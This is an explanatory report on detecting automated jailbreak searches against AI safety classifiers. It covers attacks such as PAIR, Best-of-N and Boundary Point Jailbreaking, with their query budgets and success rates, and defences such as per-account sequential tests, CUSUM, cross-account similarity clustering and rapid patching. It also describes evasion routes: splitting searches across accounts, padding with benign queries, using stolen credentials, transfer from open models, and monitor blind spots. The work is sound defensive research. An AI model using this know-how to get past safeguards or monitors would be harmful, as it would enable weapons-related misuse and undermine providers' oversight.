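# Detecting automated jailbreak search by account and patching jailbreaks quickly

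## How automated jailbreak search works and what a provider can see of it

Automated jailbreak search uses a computer program to find inputs that get past an AI model's safeguards. The program sends the model many queries and uses the replies to revise its prompt until one version works. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with biological weapons, and add filters around the models. A search may need a few dozen queries or several hundred thousand, depending on how strong those safeguards are. The company that runs the model (the provider) receives all of these queries, which gives it a chance to notice the search and stop the accounts behind it. Once it learns of a working prompt, it can also change the safeguard to block that prompt.

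### Basic terms

A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model give help that its safeguards should refuse. Many jailbreaks work for only one request. A *universal jailbreak* is one that works across a whole class of forbidden requests, such as questions about biological weapons. Davies (2025), of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compared it in *State of Jailbreaks* to a recipe that a user can follow repeatedly to get accurate harmful information, which a dangerous project with many steps would require. UK AISI is a government body that tests the safeguards of leading models. Anthropic sets a similar bar in its own tests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a programme in which outside testers looked for a strategy that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as an answer from a model without safeguards.

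A *safety classifier* is a separate AI system that reads requests or replies and blocks those it judges harmful. A *flag* is its decision that a request or reply breaks the rules. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-known example. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a version in which Anthropic fine-tuned the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used them to guard that same model against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attacker then has to get past both the model's own training to refuse and the classifier.

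A *stateless classifier* judges each query or conversation alone. It is like a bicycle lock with a four-digit code, which keeps no record of wrong guesses, so a patient thief can try all 10,000 codes. A *stateful classifier* also uses earlier queries, from one account or many, when it judges a new one, much as a cash machine counts wrong PINs and keeps the card after the third.

*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the difference between stateless and stateful classifiers. For a sequence of queries x₁, x₂, …, a stateless classifier computes C(xₜ), which is 1 for "block" and 0 for "allow" and depends only on the query xₜ. A stateful classifier computes Cₛ(xₜ, Sₜ₋₁), where the state Sₜ₋₁ is some record of the earlier traffic. After each query, a rule U updates the record to Sₜ = U(Sₜ₋₁, xₜ). The provider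 chooses what the record contains, such as a count of flags for each account or a set of groups of similar queries. According to the paper, most safety classifiers now in use are stateless, although some of the smaller ones in production keep state across a user's requests.

### The search loop

A search program repeatedly proposes a revised prompt, sends it as a query, observes the result, and keeps or discards the revision. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes an early and influential example, PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement). In PAIR, one language model, the attacker, writes a candidate prompt for the target model. A judge model then reads the prompt and the target's reply and decides whether the target gave the forbidden help. If the target did not, the attacker model receives the prompt, the reply and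 the verdict, and writes a new prompt. The full text of a refusal can give the attacker model a lot of useful information for this revision.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) describes a program that makes random changes to the surface of a request, such as its capitalisation, and stops at the first harmful answer. It doesn't use earlier attempts to choose later ones, so it is a search only in a loose sense. The provider still receives much the same traffic as it would from a program that learns, with one request repeated many times in slightly different forms.

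An attacker facing a safety classifier usually learns only one bit of information from each query, whether it was blocked, and a good classifier blocks nearly all of them. Suppose one candidate prompt gets 1 in 1,000 test requests past the classifier and a slightly better one gets 2 in 1,000. The search program would have to send each candidate roughly 12,000 times to tell them apart with ordinary statistical confidence, and a search makes a great many such comparisons. If the candidates succeeded on 50% and 60% of test requests, about 200 queries each would be enough. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which UK AISI researchers developed for this setting, takes advantage of this difference by comparing candidates first on easier tests, where their success rates are further apart, and working up to the real request.

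A low success rate per attempt also gives limited protection, because an attacker can try many times. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for weaknesses, gives the chance that a single attack attempt obtains help with chemical weapons. In reports from November 2026, it was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If each attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in N attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. At 1.4%, that is about 51% after 50 attempts and 76% after 100. Real requests vary in difficulty, so the average rises more slowly than this formula predicts, because the easy requests succeed early and leave mostly hard ones.

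### Query budgets

Chao and colleagues allowed PAIR at most 90 queries per request, whereas GCG, an older method that needs access to a model's internals, used about 256,000. Against the models of that time, PAIR's successful runs averaged 10 queries for Vicuna, a small open model, about 24 for GPT-4 and 56 for Meta's Llama 2. These averages exclude failed runs, and PAIR found jailbreaks for 48 of 100 test requests on GPT-4 and only 4 on Llama 2. If every failed run used all 90 queries, PAIR needed about 120 queries per jailbreak for GPT-4 and 2,200 for Llama 2. The provider also receives the queries from failed runs, so these larger figures better indicate what it could detect.

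Best-of-N uses more samples, up to 10,000 per request. At that limit, its attack success rate (the share of harmful requests for which it finds a jailbreak) was 89% on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sending each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet once, unchanged, worked for 0.6% of them. With 100 samples, the rate was already 41% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% on GPT-4o, where the samples cost $9. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful prompt again, it drew a harmful answer only about a fifth of the time.

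They also fitted a curve to their results, −log(ASR) = aN⁻ᵇ, where ASR is the attack success rate, N is the number of samples, and a and b are constants for each model. They used it to predict the text results at 10,000 samples from those at 1,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the success rate follows a clean power law, so a provider should be wary of using a small test to estimate how far an attacker with a very large budget would get.

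Figures from different papers are hard to compare because each team chose its own targets, requests and limits. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore gave 11 attacks the same limit of 100 queries to the target for each of 200 harmful requests. Averaged over five models, Best-of-N succeeded on 81.3% of requests and PAIR on 60.8%, but on GPT-4o PAIR did better, succeeding on 78.5% against 54.5%. On one small Llama model, the ranking also changed with the number of queries, with TAP ahead of Best-of-N after 5 and behind it after 100. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found similar reversals, and a case where an apparent success rate of 100% fell to 50% when a model, rather than a simple check for refusal phrases, graded the answers.

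He and colleagues count queries to the target separately from calls to any helper model that the attacker runs. A provider can see only the queries to its own model, and some attacks shift most of their work to the helper. ReNeLLM, one of the 11 attacks, needed about four queries to the target on average, but it did heavy rewriting beforehand. The same team built a new attack that succeeded on 85% of requests to GPT-5 within 20 queries.

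Attacks need more attempts when safeguards are strong. In *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026), an attack with 40 queries per request succeeded on an average of 86.8% of requests across five open models, but on only 31% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, up from 14% with 5 queries. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) concludes that a cap on attempts adds a lot of protection if a model's safeguards are strong and very little if they are weak. Safeguards also vary in strength by subject within one model. Davies reported that his team needed about 5 hours to jailbreak a model on the biological requests that its provider had worked hardest to block, and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Most of the budgets above come from tests on general harmful requests, where safeguards are weaker.

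### Boundary Point Jailbreaking

Attacks on the best-protected subjects have the largest budgets. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) attacked the classifiers that two providers use against biological misuse. The only feedback their program got was whether each query had been flagged. On 6 and 7 November 2025, the search took about 800,000 queries and $210 against the classifier that screens requests to OpenAI's GPT-5. Against the Constitutional Classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5, as they stood on 27 November 2025, it took about 660,000 queries and $330. By comparison, a simple classifier that the team made by prompting a small OpenAI model took 25,000 to 30,000 queries to defeat.

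In both cases the search produced a universal jailbreak. The team ran the search on a small number of questions, then tested the jailbreak on biological questions not used in the search, scoring the answers for specific technical details. The jailbreak raised the average score from zero to 75.6% for GPT-5 and 25.5% for Claude, and basic follow-up prompting raised Claude's score to 68%.

| Search | Target | What the program learns from each query | Queries | Result |
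|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (Chao and colleagues) | GPT-4 | Full reply and a verdict | Up to 90 per request | Jailbreaks for 48% of requests |
| Best-of-N (Hughes and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Only whether to stop | Up to 10,000 per request | Jailbreaks for 78% of requests |
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking (Davies and colleagues) | GPT-5's input classifier | Blocked or allowed | About 800,000 in all | Universal jailbreak |
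| Boundary Point Jailbreaking (Davies and colleagues) | Constitutional Classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Blocked or allowed | About 660,000 in all | Universal jailbreak |

PAIR and Best-of-N run a new search for every request, while Boundary Point Jailbreaking searches once for a jailbreak that the attacker can reuse across the whole subject. The search effort per harmful answer therefore falls with each reuse.

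Several conditions made the searches easier than they would be for an outsider. The accounts were exempt from bans, and Davies and colleagues say that the repeated flags would likely have got standard accounts banned. The program attacked only the classifier, while a simple jailbreak found by a person got past the main model's own refusals. The dollar cost also excludes skilled labour. The method took months to develop, and UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a summary for general readers, adds that a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with help.

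Still, the result is a large change from what people had managed by hand. In a public contest in early 2025, with prizes of up to 15,000 dollars, participants spent about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats attacking a version of Constitutional Classifiers and found one fully universal jailbreak. Invited testers in an earlier programme spent an estimated 4,720 hours, though *Constitutional Classifiers* says this may be too high because it relies on the testers' own reports. According to Sabolić and colleagues, nobody in Anthropic's bug-bounty programme found a universal jailbreak. The automated search needed about twice as many queries as the public contest, but almost no human hours once the program was written.

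The price of a jailbreak has since diverged between providers. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated in July 2026 what a universal jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber attacks would cost on four leading models. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated 14,000 dollars, but found them for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under 300 dollars each.

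### What the search looks like from the provider's side

A search against a strong classifier is conspicuous in a provider's traffic. It sends many similar queries quickly, and the classifier flags a large share of them. Ordinary users seldom produce that combination. Anthropic's researchers relied on this difference when they counted the queries in their own testing programme. They included only users for whom the classifier refused more than 5% of queries, to leave out people using the access for something else.

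A stateless classifier uses none of this. It can treat the 600,000th query exactly as it treated the first, even if it flagged most of those in between. Better training may raise the number of queries a search needs, but it does not stop the attacker from sending them. Davies and colleagues therefore recommend that providers supplement defences that examine one interaction at a time with batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many queries. Sabolić and colleagues later found that grouping similar queries stops most searches of this kind if the attacker does not adapt to it. An attacker can also divide a search among many accounts so that no single account shows the full volume.

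He and colleagues treat queries to the target as the scarce resource in an attack for much the same reason. Commercial providers limit how many queries a customer may send, and they may warn, restrict or suspend customers who repeatedly send harmful ones. How scarce queries are depends on how well a provider enforces those rules, and the published searches mostly ran without enforcement.

### Jailbreaks that leave little or no record

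Monitoring can only catch a search that takes place on the provider's own systems, and many jailbreaks come from elsewhere. Some come from people who need few attempts. Davies said that his team had jailbroken every model it had tried, breaking one in about 10 minutes with a public attack it already knew and another, released six months later, in over seven hours. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that Cisco researchers had got biological weapons information out of major chatbots within five turns of conversation, which leaves an account monitor almost nothing to count.

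Some jailbreaks come from a search on a different model than the target. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its trained parameters, and run a search on it privately. The target's provider then receives only the finished prompt. In *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026), prompts from a search on the small open model Qwen3-8B worked for 64% of requests on OpenAI's o4-mini and 71.3% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a podcast with Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon University and Gray Swan, also describes using small open models to find jailbreaks for frontier systems. Sometimes an attacker can reuse an existing jailbreak instead of searching. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for an earlier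 DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

A jailbreak that works on one model may not work on another. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that transfer depends on how strongly the jailbreak works on the first model and how similarly the two models represent text internally. They could also make transfer more likely without sending the target any harmful queries. In older tests by Chao and colleagues, prompts that had worked on GPT-4 worked 44% of the time on Gemini but no more than 2% of the time on Llama 2 and two Claude models. The strongest classifiers seem to resist transfer best. Davies and colleagues knew of no transfer attack that had produced a universal jailbreak against Constitutional Classifiers or GPT-5's input classifier for biological misuse. If that still holds, a strong classifier also pushes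 automated attackers to search on the provider's own systems, where their queries leave a record.

### What each defence aims at

Detection is meant to interrupt the search. If the provider closes a program's account after a few hundred flags, the program loses the feedback it was learning from, perhaps long before it has a working prompt. The provider does not need to know what the finished jailbreak would look like. But detection offers little protection against a finished prompt that comes from another model or a skilled person.

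Patching takes effect later and aims to shorten the *exposure window*, the time during which people can use a working jailbreak before the provider blocks it. *Rapid response* is the practice of changing a deployed safeguard soon after a new jailbreak appears, so that the jailbreak and its variants stop working. It applies to jailbreaks from any source, as long as someone at the company notices them. A patch leaves the search method intact, though, and UK AISI warns that Boundary Point Jailbreaking is a general algorithm, not a one-off flaw that a provider can patch. After a provider blocks one prompt, an attacker with a working account can run the program again to look for another.

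## Scoring a single account and setting the alarm threshold

To stop a search, a provider has to find the account behind it among millions of others. Account-level detection scores each account on its whole history of queries and flags, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. A low threshold catches searches early, but it also raises false alarms on honest customers, some of whom look a lot like attackers.

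### Signals in an account's history

| Signal | Searches it catches | Legitimate accounts that look similar |
|---|---|---|
| Number of queries | Searches with very large budgets | Companies that serve many customers through one account; evaluation scripts |
| Number of flags | Long searches against a strong classifier | Safety testers; any very busy account |
| Share of queries flagged | Short searches as well as long ones | Biologists; security staff; safety testers |
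| Near-identical prompts | Programs that keep revising one prompt, such as PAIR and Best-of-N | Evaluation scripts; apps that put every customer's question into the same template |
| Timing | Programs that run day and night, or retry the moment a query fails | Scheduled jobs; staff in other time zones |
| Queries close to the classifier's decision boundary | Programs that are learning what the classifier allows | Specialists whose normal questions fall close to forbidden ones |

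Counting flags singles out different accounts than measuring the share of queries flagged. If the classifier flags 0.35% of ordinary queries, an app that sends a million queries a day collects 3,500 flags a day without any misuse. A biologist who sends 50 queries may collect only five flags, but that is 10% of the biologist's queries.

The decision boundary is the score at which a classifier switches from allowing queries to blocking them. Only the provider can see the score each query receives. Queries that are always blocked or always allowed give an attacker little information, so the scores from a search tend to collect around the boundary. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes an earlier detector for image classifiers that uses this pattern, flagging an account when many of its images receive almost equal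 probabilities for the two most likely labels.

The order of queries can also help distinguish attacks from harmless traffic. Frames from a security camera are nearly identical, so a detector that looks only for similar queries can mistake them for an attack. In a real attack, each query depends on the result of the one before, which leaves a pattern over time in the classifier's outputs. Lee and colleagues' method finds groups of similar images, then checks them for this pattern. It detected up to 100% of the attacks and wrongly flagged at most 6% of harmless query sequences, compared with 42% for an earlier detector. Like the camera, an evaluation script for a language model sends many similar queries but normally doesn't choose each one based on the last answer. The method would need testing on text before a provider relied on it, and a 6% false-positive rate is far too high for a company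 with millions of accounts.

### What the provider has to log

To count flags, the provider needs only an account identifier, a time and the classifier's decision for each query. To measure closeness to the boundary, it also needs the raw score, and to compare prompts, it needs their text or a numerical summary of it. It should also record the classifier's version, because a new version can suddenly change the flag rate.

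By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days. These logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. When its classifiers flag a chat as a violation, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven years.

Some business customers have zero-data-retention contracts, under which the provider does not store their prompts or the model's responses after handling a request. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its existing safety systems for these customers were stateless, so they could not detect someone who repeatedly probed the safeguards. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers under its zero-retention arrangements, so it can count an account's flags, but it can't compare the prompts or reread them later to check whether the flags were right. Microsoft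 warns its Azure OpenAI customers that detection may be less accurate when they switch to modified monitoring without human review.

Anthropic stopped offering zero retention by default for its most capable models on 9 June 2026. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day retention period and gives Best-of-N as an example of an attack that becomes visible only across many requests. Staff cannot read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. *Covered Models* describes a temporary exception that lets some business customers use the Fable models with zero retention while Anthropic builds an alternative. Anthropic's real-time classifiers and enforcement still apply to these customers.

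Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an alternative system that stores recent traffic in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's automated monitoring analyses a rolling window of that traffic and sends alerts to the customer. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the system entered public beta in November and that its alerts contain neither prompts nor responses. OpenAI previewed a similar system in August, in which OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert and can use them to decide on enforcement.

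These systems can score an account over time without giving the provider's staff access to its conversations, so the customer's staff have to check whether an alert is right. That should work well if the attacker is a rogue employee or someone using stolen credentials, but less well if the customer itself is running the search.

### A simple counting rule

The simplest alarm counts flags over a fixed period. Elastic, which makes log-search and security software, publishes such rules for AWS Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. Bedrock customers can set up filters called guardrails, which serve as a safety classifier. Elastic's rule *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Violations by a Single User* runs every 10 minutes over the previous hour's logs and raises an alert if one user has violated the guardrails more than once with the same model and cloud account. A second rule,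 *Unusual High Confidence Content Filter Blocks Detected*, requires more than five blocks in the hour and counts only those made with high confidence, in categories such as violence, misconduct and attempts to manipulate the model.

A fixed count applies the same threshold to quiet and busy accounts. The table shows each rule's chance of raising an alert in a given hour, assuming that every query is independently flagged with the same probability and that every flag counts.

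| Account | Queries per hour | Flag rate | More than 1 flag | More than 5 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 20 | 0.35% | 0.2% | Almost 0% |
| Specialist, such as a biologist | 20 | 10% | 61% | 1% |
| Company's app | 1,000 | 0.35% | 86% | 14% |
| Search program | 1,000 | 30% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Both rules catch the search program, but the first would also raise alerts about the app in most hours of the day. Elastic leaves it to an analyst to sort these out by checking whether the account belongs to a person or a script, whether the activity took place at a normal time of day, and whether the user was testing a new model or guardrail policy. A company with a few hundred employees can work this way, but a provider with millions of accounts needs fewer false alarms.

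Running the rule every 10 minutes also delays detection. Davies and colleagues sent about 800,000 queries to GPT-5's classifier over two days, or roughly 2,800 every 10 minutes if spread evenly. That is a small part of such a search, but more than many smaller attacks need in total.

Using the share of flagged queries instead of the count would be fairer to the app, but it works badly for new accounts, where one flag in the first two queries is already 50%. A better rule would use both the share and the number of queries it is based on.

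### The sequential probability ratio test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed such a rule in the 1940s so that factories could stop inspecting a batch of goods as soon as the evidence was clear. His *sequential probability ratio test* updates a score after every observation. Here, each observation is whether the classifier flagged a query.

Let p₀ be the chance that the classifier flags a query from a benign account, and p₁ the chance that it flags one from a search program. After each query, the provider adds one of two amounts to the account's score S:

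- after a flag: ln(p₁/p₀), which is positive
- after a query without a flag: ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), which is negative

An account with score S has a record that is eˢ times as probable if it belongs to a search program as if it belongs to a benign user. This factor is the *likelihood ratio*. The provider raises an alarm when S reaches ln(1/α), where α is the false-alarm probability it is willing to accept. If α is one in a million, the threshold is ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8.

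With an alarm threshold of one million, a benign account has at most a one in a million chance of ever triggering a false alarm, however many queries it sends. Each query from a benign account multiplies the likelihood ratio by p₁/p₀ with probability p₀, and by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀) with probability 1 − p₀. The average multiplier is p₁ + (1 − p₁) = 1, so the ratio starts at 1 and its average stays at 1. A positive quantity with a constant average of 1 has at most a 1 in K chance of ever reaching K. A counting rule has no such limit, because a benign account that sends enough queries will eventually exceed any fixed count.

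Wald's full test also has a lower threshold, at which the factory accepts the batch and stops inspecting. A provider would leave this threshold out, since it should never permanently stop monitoring an account.

The speed of detection depends on how much the score rises per query during a search. The average rise is

D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)),

and the expected number of queries before the alarm is roughly ln(1/α)/D. Suppose that a search program gets flags on 30% of its queries. The table works through two cases, an ordinary account with a flag rate of 0.35% and a specialist's account with a rate of 10%. All three rates are assumptions for the sake of the example.

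| | Ordinary account | Specialist's account |
|---|---|---|
| Benign flag rate, p₀ | 0.35% | 10% |
| Change in score after a flag | +4.45 | +1.10 |
| Change after a query without a flag | −0.35 | −0.25 |
| Average rise per query during a search, D | 1.09 | 0.154 |
| Alarm threshold | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Expected queries before the alarm | About 13 | About 90 |

On the ordinary account, three flags bring the score to at most 13.4, just short of the threshold, so an alarm takes at least four flags. Four flags within the first 15 queries are always enough. The exact average is 14 or 15 queries, a little higher than the formula gives, because the score moves in jumps and usually overshoots the threshold. On the specialist's account, a flag is weak evidence, so an alarm takes at least 13 flags.

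An alarm after 13 or 90 queries would come long before the 660,000 queries that Davies and colleagues needed against Constitutional Classifiers. But PAIR's successful runs on GPT-4 averaged about 24 queries, so an alarm after 13 would interrupt many of them, while one after 90 would come too late for nearly all. Padding a search with harmless queries delays the alarm, but it also makes the search longer.

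In this model, lowering the target from one in a million to one in a billion adds only about 6 queries to the detection time for an ordinary account and 45 for a specialist's. To run the test, the provider needs to store only a single number per account. It could do so without keeping any prompts, as long as the contract lets it keep classifier results.

### Long histories and recent windows

A score that covers an account's whole history reacts slowly when the account's behavior changes. After 1,000 queries without a flag, an ordinary account's score would be about −353. If a thief then took over the account and began a search, the alarm would take about 340 queries instead of 13. Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen business credentials.

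The usual remedy is the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which resets the score to zero whenever it would fall below zero. A long clean history then can't offset later suspicious queries, so the search on the stolen account sets off the alarm about as fast as it would on a new one. However, the guarantee against false alarms is weaker. With the same threshold, a benign account will eventually set off a false alarm, though it will average at least a million queries between them. If 10 million accounts each sent 20 queries a day, that would allow up to 200 false alarms a day. A threshold of ln(1,000,000,000), or about 20.7, would reduce this to at most one every five days.

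A provider can also judge only the most recent queries. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on the related problem of detecting when a stream of jailbreak prompts comes from an attack method outside a known set. The short-memory detector averaged the evidence over the last 10 prompts and raised an alarm when the average stayed above a threshold three times in a row, so only the last 12 prompts mattered. The long-memory detector accumulated evidence over the whole stream. It found 64.8% of the new methods, compared with 45.8% for the short-memory detector. After a switch between methods, however, its score could still reflect old evidence, which the short-memory detector no longer counted after 12 prompts. A provider could reasonably run both, since a long memory suits a slow search on one account and a short memory suits a sudden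 change in an account's behaviour.

### Where the independence assumption fails

The one-in-a-million limit holds only if each flag is independent of earlier ones, but real flags come in clusters. A student whose question gets blocked will often rephrase it and get blocked again. Many classifiers read the whole conversation, so a passage that caused one flag can cause another at every later turn. An evaluation script may send all its dangerous-looking questions one after another.

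Even a small amount of clustering makes the calculation badly wrong. Suppose an ordinary user has a 0.35% chance of a flag on a new question, but a 50% chance right after a flag. The chance that a given query starts a run of four flags is then 0.0035 × 0.5³, or about 1 in 2,300. If flags were independent, it would be 0.0035⁴, or about 1 in 7 billion. Four flags in a row set off the alarm, so with the CUSUM version about a third of ordinary accounts would cause a false alarm within their first 1,000 queries.

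One fix is to count at most one flag per conversation, or one per group of near-identical prompts, but this also discards some of the evidence against a search program, which produces such groups. Another fix is to estimate separate flag rates for queries that follow a flag and queries that don't, for both benign accounts and searches. A second flag in a row then adds much less to the score than the first. Either way, the provider should set the threshold by running the test on real accounts, and treat the formula as a starting point. Qian and colleagues similarly fixed the alarm rates they would tolerate, ran the detector on held-out streams that should not cause an alarm, and picked the lowest threshold that stayed within those limits.

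The assumed 30% flag rate for searches is also a simplification. A strong classifier blocks nearly every query at the start of a search and fewer as the prompt improves. This helps the provider, because a program flagged on every query sets off the alarm after four queries.

If the classifier gives attack queries low scores, no threshold will make the test work. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a CUSUM monitor that added up harmfulness scores over the turns of a conversation. Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak. The monitor raised an alarm in 306 of those (12.1%) and in 15.1% of the others, so it was slightly worse than chance at telling the two apart. It did poorly because many of the attacks consisted of turns that looked polite and harmless individually.

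### Base rates

Attackers are rare, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts and 100 of them run jailbreak searches. If the test wrongly flags 0.01% of legitimate accounts, it produces about 1,000 false alarms. Even if it catches every attacker, only 100 of about 1,100 alarms are correct, or about 9%. If it catches half of them, about 5% are correct.

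| False-positive rate, counted in accounts | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right, if the test catches all 100 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 10 | 91% |

Checking 1,100 alarms at 10 minutes each would take one reviewer more than four working weeks. A provider might accept that if an alarm leads only to a review, but it could hardly suspend flagged accounts automatically when 10 out of 11 belong to innocent customers.

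The sequential test can easily aim for one in a million, as the last row of the table requires, if every legitimate account has a flag rate of 0.35%. But if the provider applies the ordinary settings to a legitimate specialist with a rate of 10%, the score rises by about 0.13 per query on average. An alarm is then certain eventually, on average after little more than 100 queries. If one account in 1,000 belonged to such a specialist, these 10,000 people would eventually cause up to 10,000 false alarms, a thousand times more than all the ordinary users together.

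The provider therefore needs separate settings for different kinds of account, and evidence other than flags, such as a verified employer, to tell which kind an account is. The settings for specialists take longer to raise an alarm (90 queries in the worked example), so someone who gains access to a specialist's account has more time to search for jailbreaks before being detected.

A second signal can help separate attackers from innocent accounts. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, there is one true alarm for every 10 false ones. Suppose the provider then checks the flagged accounts for long runs of near-identical prompts, and that these runs are 100 times more common among attackers than among the falsely flagged accounts. Among the accounts with such runs, there would be 10 true alarms for every false one, so 91% of the alarms would be correct. The gain is smaller when innocent accounts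 share both traits. For example, a company that tests its own product for safety may send thousands of near-identical prompts at regular intervals and have a large share of them flagged, so it resembles an attacker on almost every signal.

### Drift in ordinary traffic

Any threshold depends on an estimate of how ordinary accounts behave, and that behaviour changes. A disease outbreak brings more questions about viruses, and a new app can send millions of similar prompts within days. Each new model or classifier the provider releases can also shift the flag rate, and Anthropic designated new versions of its most capable models on 9 June, 31 August and 9 November 2026.

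A small rise in the ordinary flag rate can cause many more false alarms. Suppose a new classifier raises that rate from 0.35% to 1% and the provider leaves the test unchanged. The limit on the false-alarm probability rises from one in a million to about 60 in a million. Among 10 million accounts, that means up to about 600 false alarms instead of 10, and the share of alarms that are correct could fall from 91% to 14%.

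To recalibrate, the provider estimates the flag rates again from recent weeks, separately for each kind of account, and adjusts the threshold until the alarm rate is back within its limit. It should leave out confirmed attackers, because their flags would make heavy flagging look normal. It should then test the new threshold on a later week that wasn't used to set it. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) studies groups of accounts that copy a model by collecting its answers. It distinguishes thresholds set from past weeks, which show how a detector would perform in use, from thresholds fitted to the attack-free version of the week under test, which show only how well the detector ranks attacks above ordinary traffic. The paper also runs each test twice, with and without the attack in the same week's traffic, and counts a detection only if the alarm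 goes off with the attack and not without it, so that an unusual week isn't mistaken for a successful detection.

Very low false-positive rates are hard to confirm. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million accounts, a provider would need to test about 3 million accounts that it knows to be legitimate and get no alarms. With 30,000 such accounts and no alarms, it could show only that the rate is below about one in 10,000.

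Before switching to a new classifier, a provider can run it on stored traffic and compare its flags with the old ones. With 30 days of logs, the provider can recompute a month of scores for every account and set the new threshold before the change. If it has no stored prompts for a customer, it can instead run both classifiers on live queries for a few weeks, keep only their decisions, and switch once it knows the new flag rate.

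## Grouping similar queries across accounts

An attacker who loses one account can continue the search from another. In the worked example above, the alarm on an ordinary account went off after about 13 queries. At that rate, the 660,000 queries that Davies and colleagues needed against Constitutional Classifiers would use up about 50,000 accounts, but a PAIR search of 90 queries would use up only seven. Queries from one search still resemble each other when they come from different accounts, so a provider can look for groups of similar queries across all its traffic.

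### Origins in image classifiers

Researchers first used this approach to protect image classifiers, which label what a picture shows. An attacker can make tiny changes to a picture of a dog until the classifier labels it a cat. Without access to the classifier's internals, the attacker usually has to send thousands of slightly different copies to find the right changes. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed detecting the attack by looking for such copies.

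Chen and colleagues' detector stores each account's recent image queries. A neural network converts every image into 256 numbers, which are similar for images that look alike. For each new image, the detector finds the 50 most similar earlier images from the same account and computes the average distance to them. If this distance is below a threshold, the provider closes the account. The researchers chose a threshold that would flag 0.1% of ordinary images sent in random order.

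They judged the defense by the number of detections, because each one would force the attacker to open a new account. One standard attack caused 288 detections over about 14,700 queries, and another caused 6,377 over about 325,000. Both were detected about once every 51 queries, which is close to the fastest possible rate for a method that needs 50 earlier images. The most effective evasion they tried still caused 97 detections per successful attack. Storage cost at most 14 cents a month for a user who sent queries at the maximum rate that Google's image service allowed.

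This defence relies on new accounts being expensive. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) assumes that an attacker has many accounts. Blacklight compares each image with earlier ones from all accounts and rejects a matching query without closing the account, so an honest user loses only one query to a false alarm.

To make the comparison fast, Blacklight rounds the pixel values, divides the image into short overlapping runs of pixels and computes a hash of each run, a short code that is practically impossible to turn back into the original data. Blacklight keeps 50 hashes as the image's fingerprint and flags a new image if it shares more than 25 of them with any earlier image. The fingerprints of a million images take up about 2 gigabytes, and the provider can clear them once a day.

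Blacklight detected most attacks after two to six queries, and no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. It wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary images. When Li and colleagues tested the 2019 method against attackers who continued from new accounts, 78% to 100% of the attacks succeeded. That method cleared its memory after each detection, so it flagged fewer than 2% of the attack queries.

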